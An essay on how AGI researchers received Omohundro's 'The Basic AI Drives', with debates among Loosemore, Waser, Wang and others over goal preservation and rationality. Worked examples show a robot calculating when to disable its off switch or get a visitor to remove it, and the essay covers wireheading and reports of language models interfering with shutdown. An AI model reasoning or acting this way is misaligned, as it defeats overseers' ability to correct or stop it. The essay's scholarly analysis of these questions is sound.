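# How AGI researchers received Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives"

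## The paper, the conference and the steps of the argument

"The Basic AI Drives" is a ten-page paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro about how advanced artificial intelligence would behave if it were designed without special care. Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal, even one as harmless as playing chess, will try to improve itself, keep its goal unchanged, stay running and gather resources. He called these tendencies the basic AI drives. In March 2008 he presented the argument to people who were trying to build such systems, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term AGI refers both to a machine that can handle a wide range of problems, including new ones, and to the field that aims to build one. Many AGI researchers rejected the argument, but they objected to different parts of it.

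The argument depends on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with some other goal. For a chess robot, winning games might be the final goal and getting electricity an instrumental one. The drives are instrumental, so no programmer has to put them in. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's website, compares them with human and animal drives, in that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

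### The Memphis conference

AGI-08 met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008, according to *AGI 2008*, its entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp. Its organisers thought that AI research had drifted into specialised problems and wanted to return it to its original aim of building thinking machines. Pei Wang of Temple University, Ben Goertzel of the company Novamente and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis edited the proceedings. "The Basic AI Drives" appears in the AGI-08 list of papers under a workshop held after the main conference.

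That workshop dealt with the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological" implications of AGI. Its organisers wrote on the AGI-08 workshop page that earlier discussions had not always drawn on the technical details of the science, and they wanted one that did. J. Storrs Hall spoke there on "Engineering Utopia", and Goertzel spoke on the stages by which an AGI might develop ethically.

Omohundro had ties to this group. The AGI-08 programme lists him as chair of the panel on reasoning and as a member, with Wang and four others, of a panel on future directions for AGI research, which Goertzel chaired. In his paper, he thanks Goertzel and Hall for discussing its ideas with him. Mark Waser, who later wrote about the drives, refereed papers for the conference.

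Omohundro had a ten-minute slot on 3 March. He later posted a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), which he revised for clarity. It follows the paper's order but leaves out much of its detail. He had put the paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), online on 30 November 2007, and the proceedings followed in February 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* restates in plainer terms a more mathematical paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007). He presented that paper at the 2007 Singularity Summit and built it on John von Neumann's work in microeconomics.

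### From a goal to a utility function

Omohundro starts the talk by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal, and it applies whether the system uses neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. This assumption looks weak, but much of his later argument depends on it.

A capable enough system can change its own software or hardware. Most actions affect one situation, but a better learning algorithm improves everything the system does afterwards, so the possible gain is very large. The possible loss is just as large, because a change that subtly alters the system's goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. A system that can foresee both outcomes will examine itself in detail before making any change.

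Omohundro thought the builders could not prevent self-modification simply by forbidding it. If they lock the system out of its own machine code, and a change to that code would serve its goals, it will try to get around the lock. If they give it a "revulsion" at altering its own code, it can build a separate program to do the improved computation, or add a layer on top of the old code and make its changes there. Omohundro also mentions that the system could persuade the human operator to make the change.

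Self-modification also gives the system a reason to work out what its goals are and record them explicitly. Its builders may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm, and a goal that exists only as a side effect of some piece of code may well be lost when a future version of the system rewrites that code. If the system has several goals, it also needs a way to trade one against another, such as an hour of chess practice against an hour of checkers. A utility function does this by giving each possible outcome a number for how much the system prefers it.

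Most choices involve uncertainty, so the system needs to weigh outcomes by their probability as well. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. Omohundro appealed here to the expected utility theorem of economics. On his statement of it, an agent must behave as if it maximised this sum, for some utility function and some set of probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence). An agent that does otherwise is open to exploitation, which he defined as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values.

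His example was a traveller with circular preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, the traveller drives to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. Each leg seems like an improvement, but the traveller ends up in the same city with less fuel. A stranger who noticed the pattern could charge a small fee for every leg and collect it indefinitely.

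Inconsistent probabilities make an agent exploitable in the same way, through what Omohundro called "dutch bets". As an invented example, suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not. It will then have spent $1.20 to receive exactly one dollar, whatever the weather.

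Such mistakes are a disadvantage in markets and natural selection only when a competitor is already exploiting them. A machine that inspects its own structure can look for weaknesses nobody has found yet, and Omohundro expected it to remove them wherever the repair did not take too many resources. Taken to its limit, this process would produce the rational agent of economics. Omohundro concedes that full rationality will usually require more computation than a real system has, so real systems will approximate it.

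The theorem concerns behaviour, and an agent could satisfy it without storing a utility function. The reasoning about self-modification supports the further claim that a system will write one down. Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still doubt that a working AGI would contain an explicit utility function. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales discusses only the behavioural part of this reasoning. He describes it as a "surprisingly simple argument" for predicting what AGIs will do and credits Omohundro as one of its inspirations.

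The paper discusses systems that begin without a single coherent set of preferences. Omohundro granted that the human mind may be a collection of parts with different desires, and that companies, countries and beehives certainly are. He expected the parts to extend their influence and to find that quarrelling harms them. For example, a couple who spend their free time arguing over how to spend it would both be better off with a joint plan. He thought this pushed the whole towards one utility function, but he allowed that some structures might keep their diversity of preferences indefinitely, which is a bigger concession than the ten-minute version suggests.

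### What the system protects

Once a system has a utility function, it uses that function to judge every proposed change, including changes to the function itself. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who would alter it to love burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the current agent decides whether to allow the change, and by its present values the result would be a disaster. It therefore protects its utility function, for instance with spare copies, error correction and encryption. This tendency of a system to prevent changes to its own final goals is called goal preservation.

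Omohundro listed three exceptions, all arising because the utility function is itself a physical thing. A system might have a utility function that refers to its own stored contents, such as "the total time for which my stored utility function equals zero". The only way to score well is to replace the function with a constant zero, after which the system has no reason to do anything. He thought no designer would want such a machine. Another system might be so short of storage that it would benefit from deleting parts of the function it never expects to use, though he called this risky because circumstances change.

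The researcher Carl Shulman contributed the remaining exception, which Omohundro found the most interesting. Retaliating often harms the agent that does it, so an opponent may not believe a threat to retaliate. An agent can serve its original goals by rewriting its utility function to value revenge for its own sake and proving to the opponent that it has done so. The threat then becomes believable, and the agent may never have to carry it out.

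Goal preservation also does not stop a system from building others with different goals. The paper's chess robot might build a helper whose only goal is sorting if it needs a lot of sorting done. This creates a possible loophole if designers try to prevent overpopulation by giving each robot the goal of having only one child. Unless they draft the rule carefully, a robot can build one child whose goal is to have many children of its own.

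The system must protect its measure of success too. A chess robot will keep a counter of games won, and if its utility function is "make this counter as large as possible", it can increase the number directly without playing chess. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. Omohundro described a case from Eurisko, an AI program of the 1970s that rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule earned a very high rating solely by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those responsible for them. Omohundro argued that a robot whose utility function refers to games actually won will foresee that tampering with the counter wins no games, and will guard against such tampering.

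Self-protection follows from almost any goal, because a machine that is off achieves nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how few assumptions the argument requires. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of games it plays, and it will play 1,000 if it stays on. There is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before the first game. The robot can disable the switch, but doing so takes time in which it could have played 20 games.

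- Leaving the switch alone gives an expected 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 games.
- Disabling it gives 1,000 − 20 = 980 games.

The robot disables the switch. Its calculation has no term for fear or a wish to live. If it has $N$ games ahead, faces a probability $p$ of shutdown and must give up $c$ games to disable the switch, it acts whenever $pN>c$. With 1,000 games ahead and 20 to give up, it acts on any risk above 2%. With a million games ahead and the same 20 to give up, the threshold falls to 0.002%.

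The designers can change this result by subtracting 100 from the robot's utility for tampering with the switch. Disabling the switch then yields 880, and the robot leaves it alone. But if the penalty covers only the robot's own tampering, and the robot can persuade a visitor to remove the switch by giving up 30 games, that option yields 970. Omohundro's reply to the revulsion proposal also applies here, because the designers have blocked one way of disabling the switch without removing the incentive to do so.

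The last drive on the list is to acquire resources. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy, and having more of these helps with almost any goal. Omohundro notes that a system can get them by exploration and trade, or by theft, fraud and murder, and that a system following this drive alone would take no account of harm to others. He thought the companion drive to use resources efficiently would have mostly good effects.

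### How much Omohundro claimed

In the abstract of his paper, Omohundro attributes the drives to sufficiently advanced systems "of any design". In Memphis he said that this included "all the systems we have discussed at this conference", whose builders were in the audience. But he also defines drives in the abstract as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was describing what happens by default, and he wanted people to design against it. "Any design" covers every architecture, but only for systems that fit the paper's opening definition by choosing their actions to accomplish a goal.

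*AI prediction case study 5*, a later analysis of the thesis, holds that more assumptions are needed to get from drives an AI could have to drives that AIs in general would have. It offers humans as possible counterexamples, since people are not expected-utility maximisers and seldom work at becoming more rational. Omohundro partly answered this in his paper, writing that people do not yet understand their own mental "machine code" and can change themselves only a little, yet still support a self-improvement industry worth billions of dollars a year. This explains why human self-improvement is slow, but not why some people avoid it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the original arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to provide formal models.

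AGI researchers mostly disputed particular premises of the argument. One premise is that goals which can be written out steer the system's behaviour, and Richard Loosemore denied that any workable AGI would be built that way. Another is that the system's final goals stay fixed while it learns, which Wang and Goertzel doubted in texts from 2012. The alarming conclusion, that a chess machine would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless designed not to, also depends on the pursuit of resources bringing the system into conflict with others. Some critics expected cooperation instead.

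The reception seems to have surprised Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalled that he had expected people to accept the problem and start working on safe designs. Instead, by his account, red-faced members of some audiences stood up and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence, and hundreds of hostile posts appeared on discussion forums. Others told him that the drives apply only to evolved systems, only to systems built on logic, or only to emotional ones. He still thought the point was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to understand.

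An early response from outside the field, by the investor and blogger Peter McCluskey, was friendlier. In *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, dated 25 March 2008, he compared the paper with the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for years. McCluskey found Omohundro better organised and more likely to persuade mainstream researchers, partly because the argument depends little on how fast AI improves. He was less happy with the paper's ending, which proposes a "universal constitution" of rights and social mechanisms to enforce them. He took this to mean that many AIs would stop any one of them from imposing its goals on the world, and saw no good reason to rely on that.

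McCluskey was most struck by Omohundro's statement in a talk that he had largely stopped working to create intelligent software because of his concerns about specifying an AI's goals safely. McCluskey does not say which talk this was, and the statement does not appear in the Memphis transcript. He reports that Omohundro changed his mind partly because Shulman had found a flaw in a utility function Omohundro had proposed, which included the goal of shutting down after a set time. The flaw involved a small chance that physics differs from what it appears to be. McCluskey gives no more detail, but the problem presumably comes from weighting utilities by their probabilities and adding them up. A possibility with a one-in-a-billion probability still dominates the sum if more than a billion times as much utility depends on it, and a machine could then have reason to keep working on that possibility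 after it should have switched itself off.

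## The mailing-list dispute over what drives an AGI

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist working on his own AGI, thought that Omohundro had unknowingly assumed one particular kind of machine. He argued this on the AGI mailing list in an exchange with Mark Waser. The exchange probably took place about a week after the Memphis talk, because a neighbouring message in the list's archive forwards an obituary dated 10 March, the MIT News Office's *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85* (2008). Loosemore went through a short summary of the drives from an earlier message, and Waser answered him point by point.

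### Goal stacks and urges

In what Loosemore called a goal stack system, the machine's goals are explicit statements in the language it uses to represent facts. The machine breaks each goal into subgoals and works through them. If its goal is to put a red pyramid on a green block, it might first clear the block and then pick up the pyramid. Loosemore accepted that this more or less works for such local, specific goals. But he wrote that nobody had built an AGI that way, and that people just assumed the method would scale up to a goal as vague as "Improve Thyself".

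Loosemore's alternative was a motivational-emotional system, in which many weak urges and constraints jointly shape what the machine does. He later described how this might work in *Safety of human-like motivation systems* (Loosemore, 2011). In this design, a swarm of simple agents does the thinking, and each agent adjusts its state to fit its neighbours. Outside signals anchor some agents, such as those connected to the retina, and the others settle around them. The motivation system is a further set of anchors, spread through the swarm, that push the thinking towards certain things. The machine therefore doesn't rely on a single sentence about being kind to people, which it could misread.

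Loosemore had drawn the distinction well before Omohundro's paper. *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, an October 2005 reply on another mailing list, SL4, quotes him as wanting a motivational system "distinct from the immediate goal stack". The reply also criticizes him for blaming the whole field for obvious flaws he had found in the outdated methods of "a small clique of researchers". Omohundro could have made a similar complaint, since he told the Memphis audience that his argument covered neural nets and genetic algorithms as well as theorem provers. Loosemore therefore had to show that the reasoning works only for goal stacks, whatever Omohundro had intended.

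### Self-improvement and rationality

If a builder puts "Improve Thyself" at the top of a goal stack, the machine has to turn the phrase into actions, but the phrase doesn't specify what counts as an improvement. Loosemore concluded that the resulting behaviour would be "completely indeterminate". In a motivational-emotional system, self-improvement could be a mere tendency, as it is in people, who usually try to get better at things without becoming obsessed. An AGI would have this tendency only if its builders put it in. Loosemore asked whether they would have to do so for the AGI to function well, and answered "kind of, yes".

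Waser disagreed entirely, replying that the goal was indeterminate only because Loosemore had supplied no way of judging success. He proposed a longer version, that the system should become more capable of achieving an arbitrary set of goals that someone will specify later. He expected this goal to push a system towards intelligence and also towards friendliness, which he was making the basis of a theory of cooperation.

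Omohundro's chess robot avoids the difficulty more simply, because it can judge a change to itself by the games it wins. Loosemore's point still applies when the final goal is vague. A machine told to make people happy has no clear measure of happiness, so it has no clear way to tell whether a new version of itself is better.

During the exchange Waser came to agree that Omohundro had a hidden premise, though he did not think it was the goal stack. He thought the premise was that the system optimises, meaning that it tries to achieve its goals as fully as it can. With this premise stated, the first drive amounts to the claim that AIs which optimise for achieving goals will want to become better at achieving goals. Waser called that "basically a definition or a tautology". The drive then holds for any AGI that optimises, but the argument depends on the substantial prediction that AGIs will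 be optimisers.

Waser had a separate argument for that prediction. Loosemore's design, as described, had no mechanism for improving the efficiency of the whole system. Waser granted that this made it safer, since such a mechanism could be a single point of failure. But he thought evolution would favour systems that had one, and that people who wanted a self-improving machine would add one. He did not see how the design could otherwise become a "seed AI", an AI that starts with modest intelligence and raises it by itself.

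The argument over rationality was similar. Loosemore asked whether "rational" meant generally sensible or strictly obedient to mathematical logic, and whether anyone could prove that rational agents achieve their goals better. He imagined a system that decides enjoying life is a good enough goal, then realises that becoming more rational will not increase its enjoyment. Waser defined rationality as taking only actions that promote your goals. Under that definition, proving that rational agents achieve their goals better requires no assumptions, but the result is much weaker than Omohundro's. The traveller who drives in circles between Memphis, Chicago and New York acts on a present preference on every leg, and so arguably meets Waser's definition despite running out of fuel.

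Waser also conceded that the strength of the drive towards rationality depends on how far the system optimises, that a goal of pleasure can stop the drive, and that more immediate goals will often come first. He did not want to present the drive as an absolute law, and thought some of Omohundro's phrasing wrongly suggested that it was one. After this concession, the machines that he and Loosemore described were rather similar. Loosemore still predicted that an explicit instruction to be rational would make a goal stack system start behaving randomly, but he had no such system to test.

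### Rewiring a preference

Loosemore offered himself as a counterexample to goal preservation. He described a settled preference of his own that he expected, as an AGI researcher, to be able to rewire one day. He had no desire to change it, but he knew that he would be perfectly happy with the new preference afterward and that the change would do no harm. He could therefore imagine going ahead, perhaps as an experiment, and he thought it almost certain that no goal stack system could do the same.

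An earlier version of the argument is less convincing. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, Loosemore (2005) wrote that he sometimes lost patience with his son, shouted, and regretted it afterwards. He would have switched off his "anger module" permanently if he could, and he held that this wish came from self-knowledge alone. But a father who regrets shouting presumably cares about his son, and removing the anger serves that concern. Omohundro's agent would also remove a component that interfered with its goals. The 2008 example is better because the preference was causing Loosemore no trouble.

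Waser thought that an ordinary conflict between goals could explain that example too. In his view, Loosemore was clearly not very attached to the preference, so a stronger goal such as curiosity could override it. Even a strong aversion might be overridden. Waser imagined someone who wants above all to be happy but suddenly lives in a society that enforces something he is strongly averse to. Any decent logic-based system, he wrote, would work out that it had to get rid of the aversion. Waser concluded that a system with several weighted goal stacks could do everything Loosemore's could, and asked how the two still differed.

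His reply implies that Loosemore would be changing a minor preference and keeping his final goals, which is compatible with Omohundro's argument. But if any goal a system gives up can be declared not final afterwards, no example could count against goal preservation. A fair test would require specifying in advance which goals are final, and nobody knows how to do that for humans.

Loosemore's other writings are also in tension with his counterexample. In 2011 he argued that an AGI that began with empathy for humans and could redesign itself would always choose designs consistent with that empathy, so its motivation "would not drift". He thought so many constraints would support one another that a cosmic ray hitting the motivation module was no more likely to produce violent motives than a cosmic ray was to give a person a working third arm. This is very close to goal preservation. The counterexample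 and the 2011 argument can both be true if an AGI's individual preferences change while the many constraints keep its general character stable, but then his objection covers only the individual preferences. He went further in the 2005 message, where he expected the first AI that chose compassion to shut down all its rivals until it could redesign their motivations.

### Does every set of urges have a utility function?

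Waser's most general reply was that for every motivational-emotional system there is a utility function exactly equivalent to the weighted sum of its urges and constraints. If he is right, Omohundro's reasoning about utility functions seems to apply to Loosemore's machine too.

An example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. A robot has an urge to explore, with weight 0.6, and an urge for company, with weight 0.4. Each option scores between 0 and 1 on exploration ($E$) and on company ($C$), and the robot always takes the option with the highest value of

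$$U = 0.6E + 0.4C.$$

A technician then offers to swap the two weights.

| Option | $E$ | $C$ | Value with present weights | Value with swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to an unfamiliar building | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Stay in the office | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Accept the technician's offer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.68 | – |

The offer scores well because rewiring is novel and the technician provides company. A robot that considers only the immediate choice will accept, since 0.68 is higher than 0.62, and will stay in the office from then on.

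A robot with the same urges, weights and scores might also look ahead. It foresees that with swapped weights it will stay in the office, and it rates that future 0.50 by its present weights, instead of 0.62. If it accepts the swap, it gains 0.06 once and loses 0.12 on every later occasion. So it refuses if it expects even one later occasion, and it has a reason to keep technicians away from its weights.

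The formula correctly describes what the short-sighted robot does, including its decision to let someone change the formula. So even if Waser is right that the function exists, it does not follow that the system will protect it. A system will preserve its goals only if it forecasts its own later behaviour and judges that behaviour by its present standards.

The function may also be more complicated than a weighted sum. Fixed weights always give a consistent ranking, but if the urges change strength with the situation, the robot might go round in circles like the traveller. Even then, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that any sequence of decisions can be explained as maximising some utility function, possibly a very obscure one. They write that calling an agent an expected utility maximiser in this abstract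 sense is "not informative".

Waser partly anticipated the problem. He said that a motivational-emotional system could not optimise unless it could discern the utility function that its urges form. Omohundro similarly expects a self-modifying system to write down its utility function. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, he describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" towards which self-improving systems move. That may well be true of a robot that already plans ahead, but the short-sighted robot has no reason to start planning ahead.

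### Loosemore's charge of logical infallibility

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Loosemore (2014) broadened his criticism from the goal stack to what he called "Canonical Logical AI". Such a machine has symbols with transparent meanings, logical rules for combining them into statements, and a motivation system that divides goal statements into subgoals and maximises expected utility. His alternative, "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", was essentially the design he had been defending for years. He counted people as examples of the swarm kind, which gave it about seven billion human-level examples, and he knew of none of the logical kind.

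The title refers to a scenario in which an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip, despite its programmers' objections. The machine knows that its reasoning can fail, because its abstract symbols are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and limited computing power forces it to cut searches short. Loosemore argued that it would carry on regardless only if its design committed it to a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which it never questions its conclusions. He expected such a machine to notice the contradiction between knowing it is fallible and acting as if it were not, and to turn itself into a swarm system.

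He then argued that only a machine bound by the doctrine could pursue efficiency fanatically enough for anyone to compare it to a sociopath. Because he considered the doctrine contradictory, he called Omohundro's whole analysis of the drives "moot".

This objection is weaker than the one about goal stacks. Expected utility already allows for uncertainty, and the chess robot in the earlier example disabled its off switch because of a 10% risk of shutdown. Doubt about its own reasoning can even restrain it. If it estimates a 30% chance that tampering with the switch will wreck it before it plays a game, the expected result of tampering falls from 980 games to 0.7 × 980 = 686, and it leaves the switch alone. But its doubt is about how many games it will play. If it learns that its designers never wanted it to disable the switch, the calculation stays the same unless its utility function gives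 weight to what they wanted. Loosemore treats a mismatch between the machine's goal and its designers' intentions as an error in the machine's reasoning, but Omohundro's robot has no reason to see it that way.

Loosemore suggested making the programmers' intentions count by adding separate "checking code" that compares the machine's motivation with what the programmers say they meant. Yudkowsky had considered the same idea and objected that a system with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replied that a system instructed to check before acting would have to ask before it rewired anyone. That seems a good answer, provided that the checking rule takes priority over the goal. But checking code would be a special precaution, and Omohundro's claim was about machines built without such precautions.

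The seven billion examples do not clearly support Loosemore either, since people generally protect themselves and many gather resources. His essay version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, is slightly more cautious than the AAAI abstract. In the essay the redesigned machine becomes "(probably) safer", while in the abstract it makes itself safe.

### Omohundro's one-sentence drives

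In 2016, Omohundro listed several objections to his argument. One, close to Loosemore's, was that the drives apply only to systems built on logic. Other people had told him that he was anthropomorphising, that his view of intelligence was insufficiently "feminine", or that autonomy was a "myth". He answered them all by reducing each drive to a conditional sentence. For example, if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are turned off, then you should try not to be turned off. He wrote similar sentences about getting resources, resisting changes to your goal, copying yourself and improving your algorithms. He said that these sentences apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, insect hives and bacteria.

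None of these sentences mentions a goal stack or any kind of logic, so they answer the objection as worded. But they describe what a system should do, and Loosemore was asking what it will do. For a system to do what it should, it has to notice that staying on would help and then act on that, which is Waser's premise about optimising again. Bacteria can respond usefully without noticing anything because natural selection has built those responses into them, but a newly built AGI has no such history.

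Omohundro had come closer to stating the premise in 2013, when he titled a text *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*. It also adds cases in which a system would accept a change to its goals. A very poor system might take payment for adopting a marketer's aims, a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system might agree to add obedience to the law to its goals to stay out of prison. In each case the system gives up part of its goals to save the rest. Loosemore's experiment on himself is different because nobody was threatening or paying him.

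### The 2014 case study

Armstrong and colleagues treated Omohundro's paper as one of five famous AI predictions, along with the proposal for the Dartmouth conference and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. They found it "nearly certainly true" that AIs could develop the drives, but objected to the claim that AIs in general would.

Several of their doubts concern the step from being exploitable to becoming a utility maximiser. A maximiser sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out, so a system that does not yet have such a function, and does not understand itself well, might decide that adopting one is too dangerous because it could lose values it failed to write down. This concern applies to Loosemore's machine, whose values lie in a mass of constraints that it may be unable to list. An agent can also be exploitable without being exploited much. People buy extended warranties, for example,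 but they seldom lose money in the same blatant way again and again, so they face little pressure to become fully rational. Groups of agents might even agree to forgo full rationality for the sake of cohesion. The argument that exploitable agents will become maximisers is strongest where competitors are ready to exploit every inconsistency.

They also had doubts about the danger. In their view, general claims about utility maximisers hold mainly for those with fairly simple goals, and gaining resources is a problem only if the system does it harmfully. They called the assumption that a realistic system would gain them harmfully "plausible but unproven".

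A commenter on *AI prediction case study 5*, the forum version of the analysis, objected to its use of humans as counterexamples, arguing that someone who gives up rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end. People who spend their wages on a trip to Tahiti do not show that they earn money for some reason other than to spend it. This is a fair defence of rationality as an instrumental goal, but it also means that the system's other goals can override the drive, as Waser had said.

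Armstrong and colleagues still thought the paper very useful as a simplified model, comparable to supply and demand curves in economics. A designer who expects an AGI to behave differently can explain where it departs from the model and why. Critics had repeatedly proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and each time the people warning of it had found flaws in the proposals. Armstrong and colleagues cite a paper by Waser for the AGI-11 conference as one example. They also counted this record as evidence, though not as proof. It is fairly weak evidence, since the people warning of the danger were also judging the proposals.

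Language models, which are not goal stacks, now provide some evidence. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models sometimes interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down while they were working on a task. This helps Omohundro against the charge that his drives require a goal stack, but it does not show that the models have a utility function or protect one. The engineer Eric Drexler remains sceptical of Omohundro's broader account. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces our deep intuitions about intelligence to our having previously known only intelligences that came from biological evolution.

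## Whether an AGI would keep its goals fixed

Omohundro's chess robot can rewrite itself many times and still have the goal of winning at chess, because it evaluates every change by its current goal. Pei Wang, who co-edited the AGI-08 proceedings, thinks a truly intelligent machine could not keep its goals fixed like this. He argued this most fully in 2012.

### How goals change in Wang's system

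Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. So an intelligent system can never be sure what its actions will lead to or have time to consider everything it knows. This definition excludes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which chooses actions by a calculation that no real computer could finish.

Wang designed his own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), for these conditions. "Motivation Management in AGI Systems", published in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the AGI-12 proceedings (Bach, Goertzel and Iklé 2012), explains how it handles goals. A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. The system works in short cycles, and when it selects a goal, it first checks whether the statement is already true. If not, it looks for an action that would directly make it true. If it has none,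 it searches its beliefs for something that would lead to the goal, and this becomes a candidate for a new goal. Wang calls the goals that people give the system "original" and the goals it produces from them "derived".

In NARS, every statement has a desire-value, which measures the evidence that the statement is desirable. A candidate goal adjusts this value, and NARS adopts the goal only if the value is high enough and it believes that it can achieve the goal. Wang explains in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, that without this step the system might act on one goal and inadvertently ruin a more important one.

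The system also gives each goal a priority, which determines how often it works on that goal. Priorities fall over time, and the system deletes the lowest-ranked goals when it runs short of storage. It ranks a derived goal by the same rules as the goal it came from, and can keep the derived goal after deleting the original.

As an invented example, suppose a household robot has the original goal of keeping its owner healthy. It believes that rest is good for health and that quiet helps people rest, so it derives the goal of keeping the house quiet. Quiet also makes it easier to hear instructions, which raises that goal's desire-value further. The owner recovers, the health goal fades, and eventually the robot has no record that the quiet was for the owner's health. It now turns visitors away because they are noisy, and the owner's health suffers from loneliness.

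Wang calls this goal alienation and compares it with what the psychologist Gordon Allport called the functional autonomy of motives. He thinks a system with limited resources can't remember where all its goals came from. Even with a complete record, it couldn't be sure whether a derived goal was still worth pursuing, since other goals might have come to depend on it. A designer could allow only derived goals that the system can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang thinks the result would be an ordinary computer with no intelligence. He also sees a good side to alienation. People now enjoy music for its own sake, whatever purpose it once served, and many successful scientists work because they enjoy it.

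Wang names Omohundro in the AGI-12 paper and considers it "very likely" that an AGI will derive goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources. He calls this "only half of the story", because the system will also have other goals and need not pursue these at all costs. He would let these goals form but try to stop them from becoming dominant. Wang therefore accepts two of Omohundro's drives but rejects goal preservation. He also grants that all of a system's goals could be described mathematically as a single goal, much as Waser had argued against Loosemore. But this combined goal would keep changing, and Wang thinks it would be of little use to a designer.

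He has kept to this general view. *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) still treats derived goals as both independent motivations and means to their parent goals.

### Final goals without a record

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), from April 2012, Wang and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a nonprofit that studied AGI safety called the Singularity Institute, disagreed about whether safety research should get ahead of research on building AGI. Wang thought this was impossible, because nobody could know how to make an AGI safe without knowing how to build one. He compared demanding a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who would never become criminals. He expected safety to come mainly from education, meaning control of the machine's experience, especially in its early years. People would learn how to educate AGIs by interacting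 with "baby AGIs".

One reader of the dialogue objected that people are terrible at educating even children, who have familiar drives and physical limits. Another replied that developers could control an AGI's upbringing far more closely than any parent. Wang himself did not think education could guarantee safety, since a well-taught system can still do harm through ignorance in a new situation. His theory raises another difficulty for education, because a machine that can outgrow its designers' goals can presumably outgrow what it was taught.

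Neither man mentioned Omohundro, but Muehlhauser used the argument for goal preservation, quoting the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of it. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but expected it to protect its final goals. On this view, Wang had failed to distinguish the two kinds of goal and had shown only that a system's instrumental goals change. Wang replied that both sides had made their beliefs clear, and the dialogue ended there.

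Muehlhauser's distinction is hard to apply to NARS. Keeping the house quiet began as a means to the owner's health. Once the robot has lost that connection, it pursues quiet for its own sake, which makes quiet a final goal by the usual definition. The distinction still makes sense, but a goal can change from a means into a final goal. The robot's final goals have changed without any decision to change them, unlike in the case Loosemore had imagined, which involved choosing to rewire a preference. A system that can't trace its goals also can't tell which of them its designers meant to be final.

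Muehlhauser could answer that NARS might derive goal preservation by its own rules. If the robot believes that the house will stay quiet only while the robot keeps wanting quiet, it can adopt the goal of continuing to want quiet. But this goal would compete with all the others and fade unless something renewed it. It would also protect whatever the robot currently wants, including goals it derived from false beliefs.

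A machine with more memory could keep records for its most important goals, and Omohundro would expect it to do so once it noticed the problem. Wang answers that no AGI will be omniscient. That is surely true, but a system can protect a few goals well without omniscience. Wang's texts also differ on how much change to expect. In the AGI-12 paper, Wang denies that an AGI's goals settle into a stable state, but in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang allows that a system may develop a fairly stable set of long-term goals, like a personality.

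### Drives without fixed goals

Even if Wang is right about goal preservation, the other drives may still apply. For example, a machine whose goal changes from playing chess to growing vegetables needs electricity for both.

Changing goals can weaken self-protection if the machine foresees the change. In the earlier example, the chess robot gave up 20 games to disable its off switch, because it faced a 10% risk of a shutdown that would have lost it 1,000 games. If it expects its interest to shift from chess to vegetables after 100 games, disabling the switch saves only 0.1 × 100 = 10 games on average, and its present goal gives vegetables no value. That is less than the 20 games it would give up, so it leaves the switch alone. A robot that doesn't foresee the change will still disable the switch.

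Wang's mechanism might even make the drives stronger, because one goal after another would raise the desire-values of staying running and gathering resources. Survival would then be a good candidate for alienation, since the system would keep deriving it while its other goals came and went. Some people come to value money in this way. Wang wants to keep such goals from dominating. Apart from education, he relies mostly on competition from the system's other goals, but many of those would support the drive.

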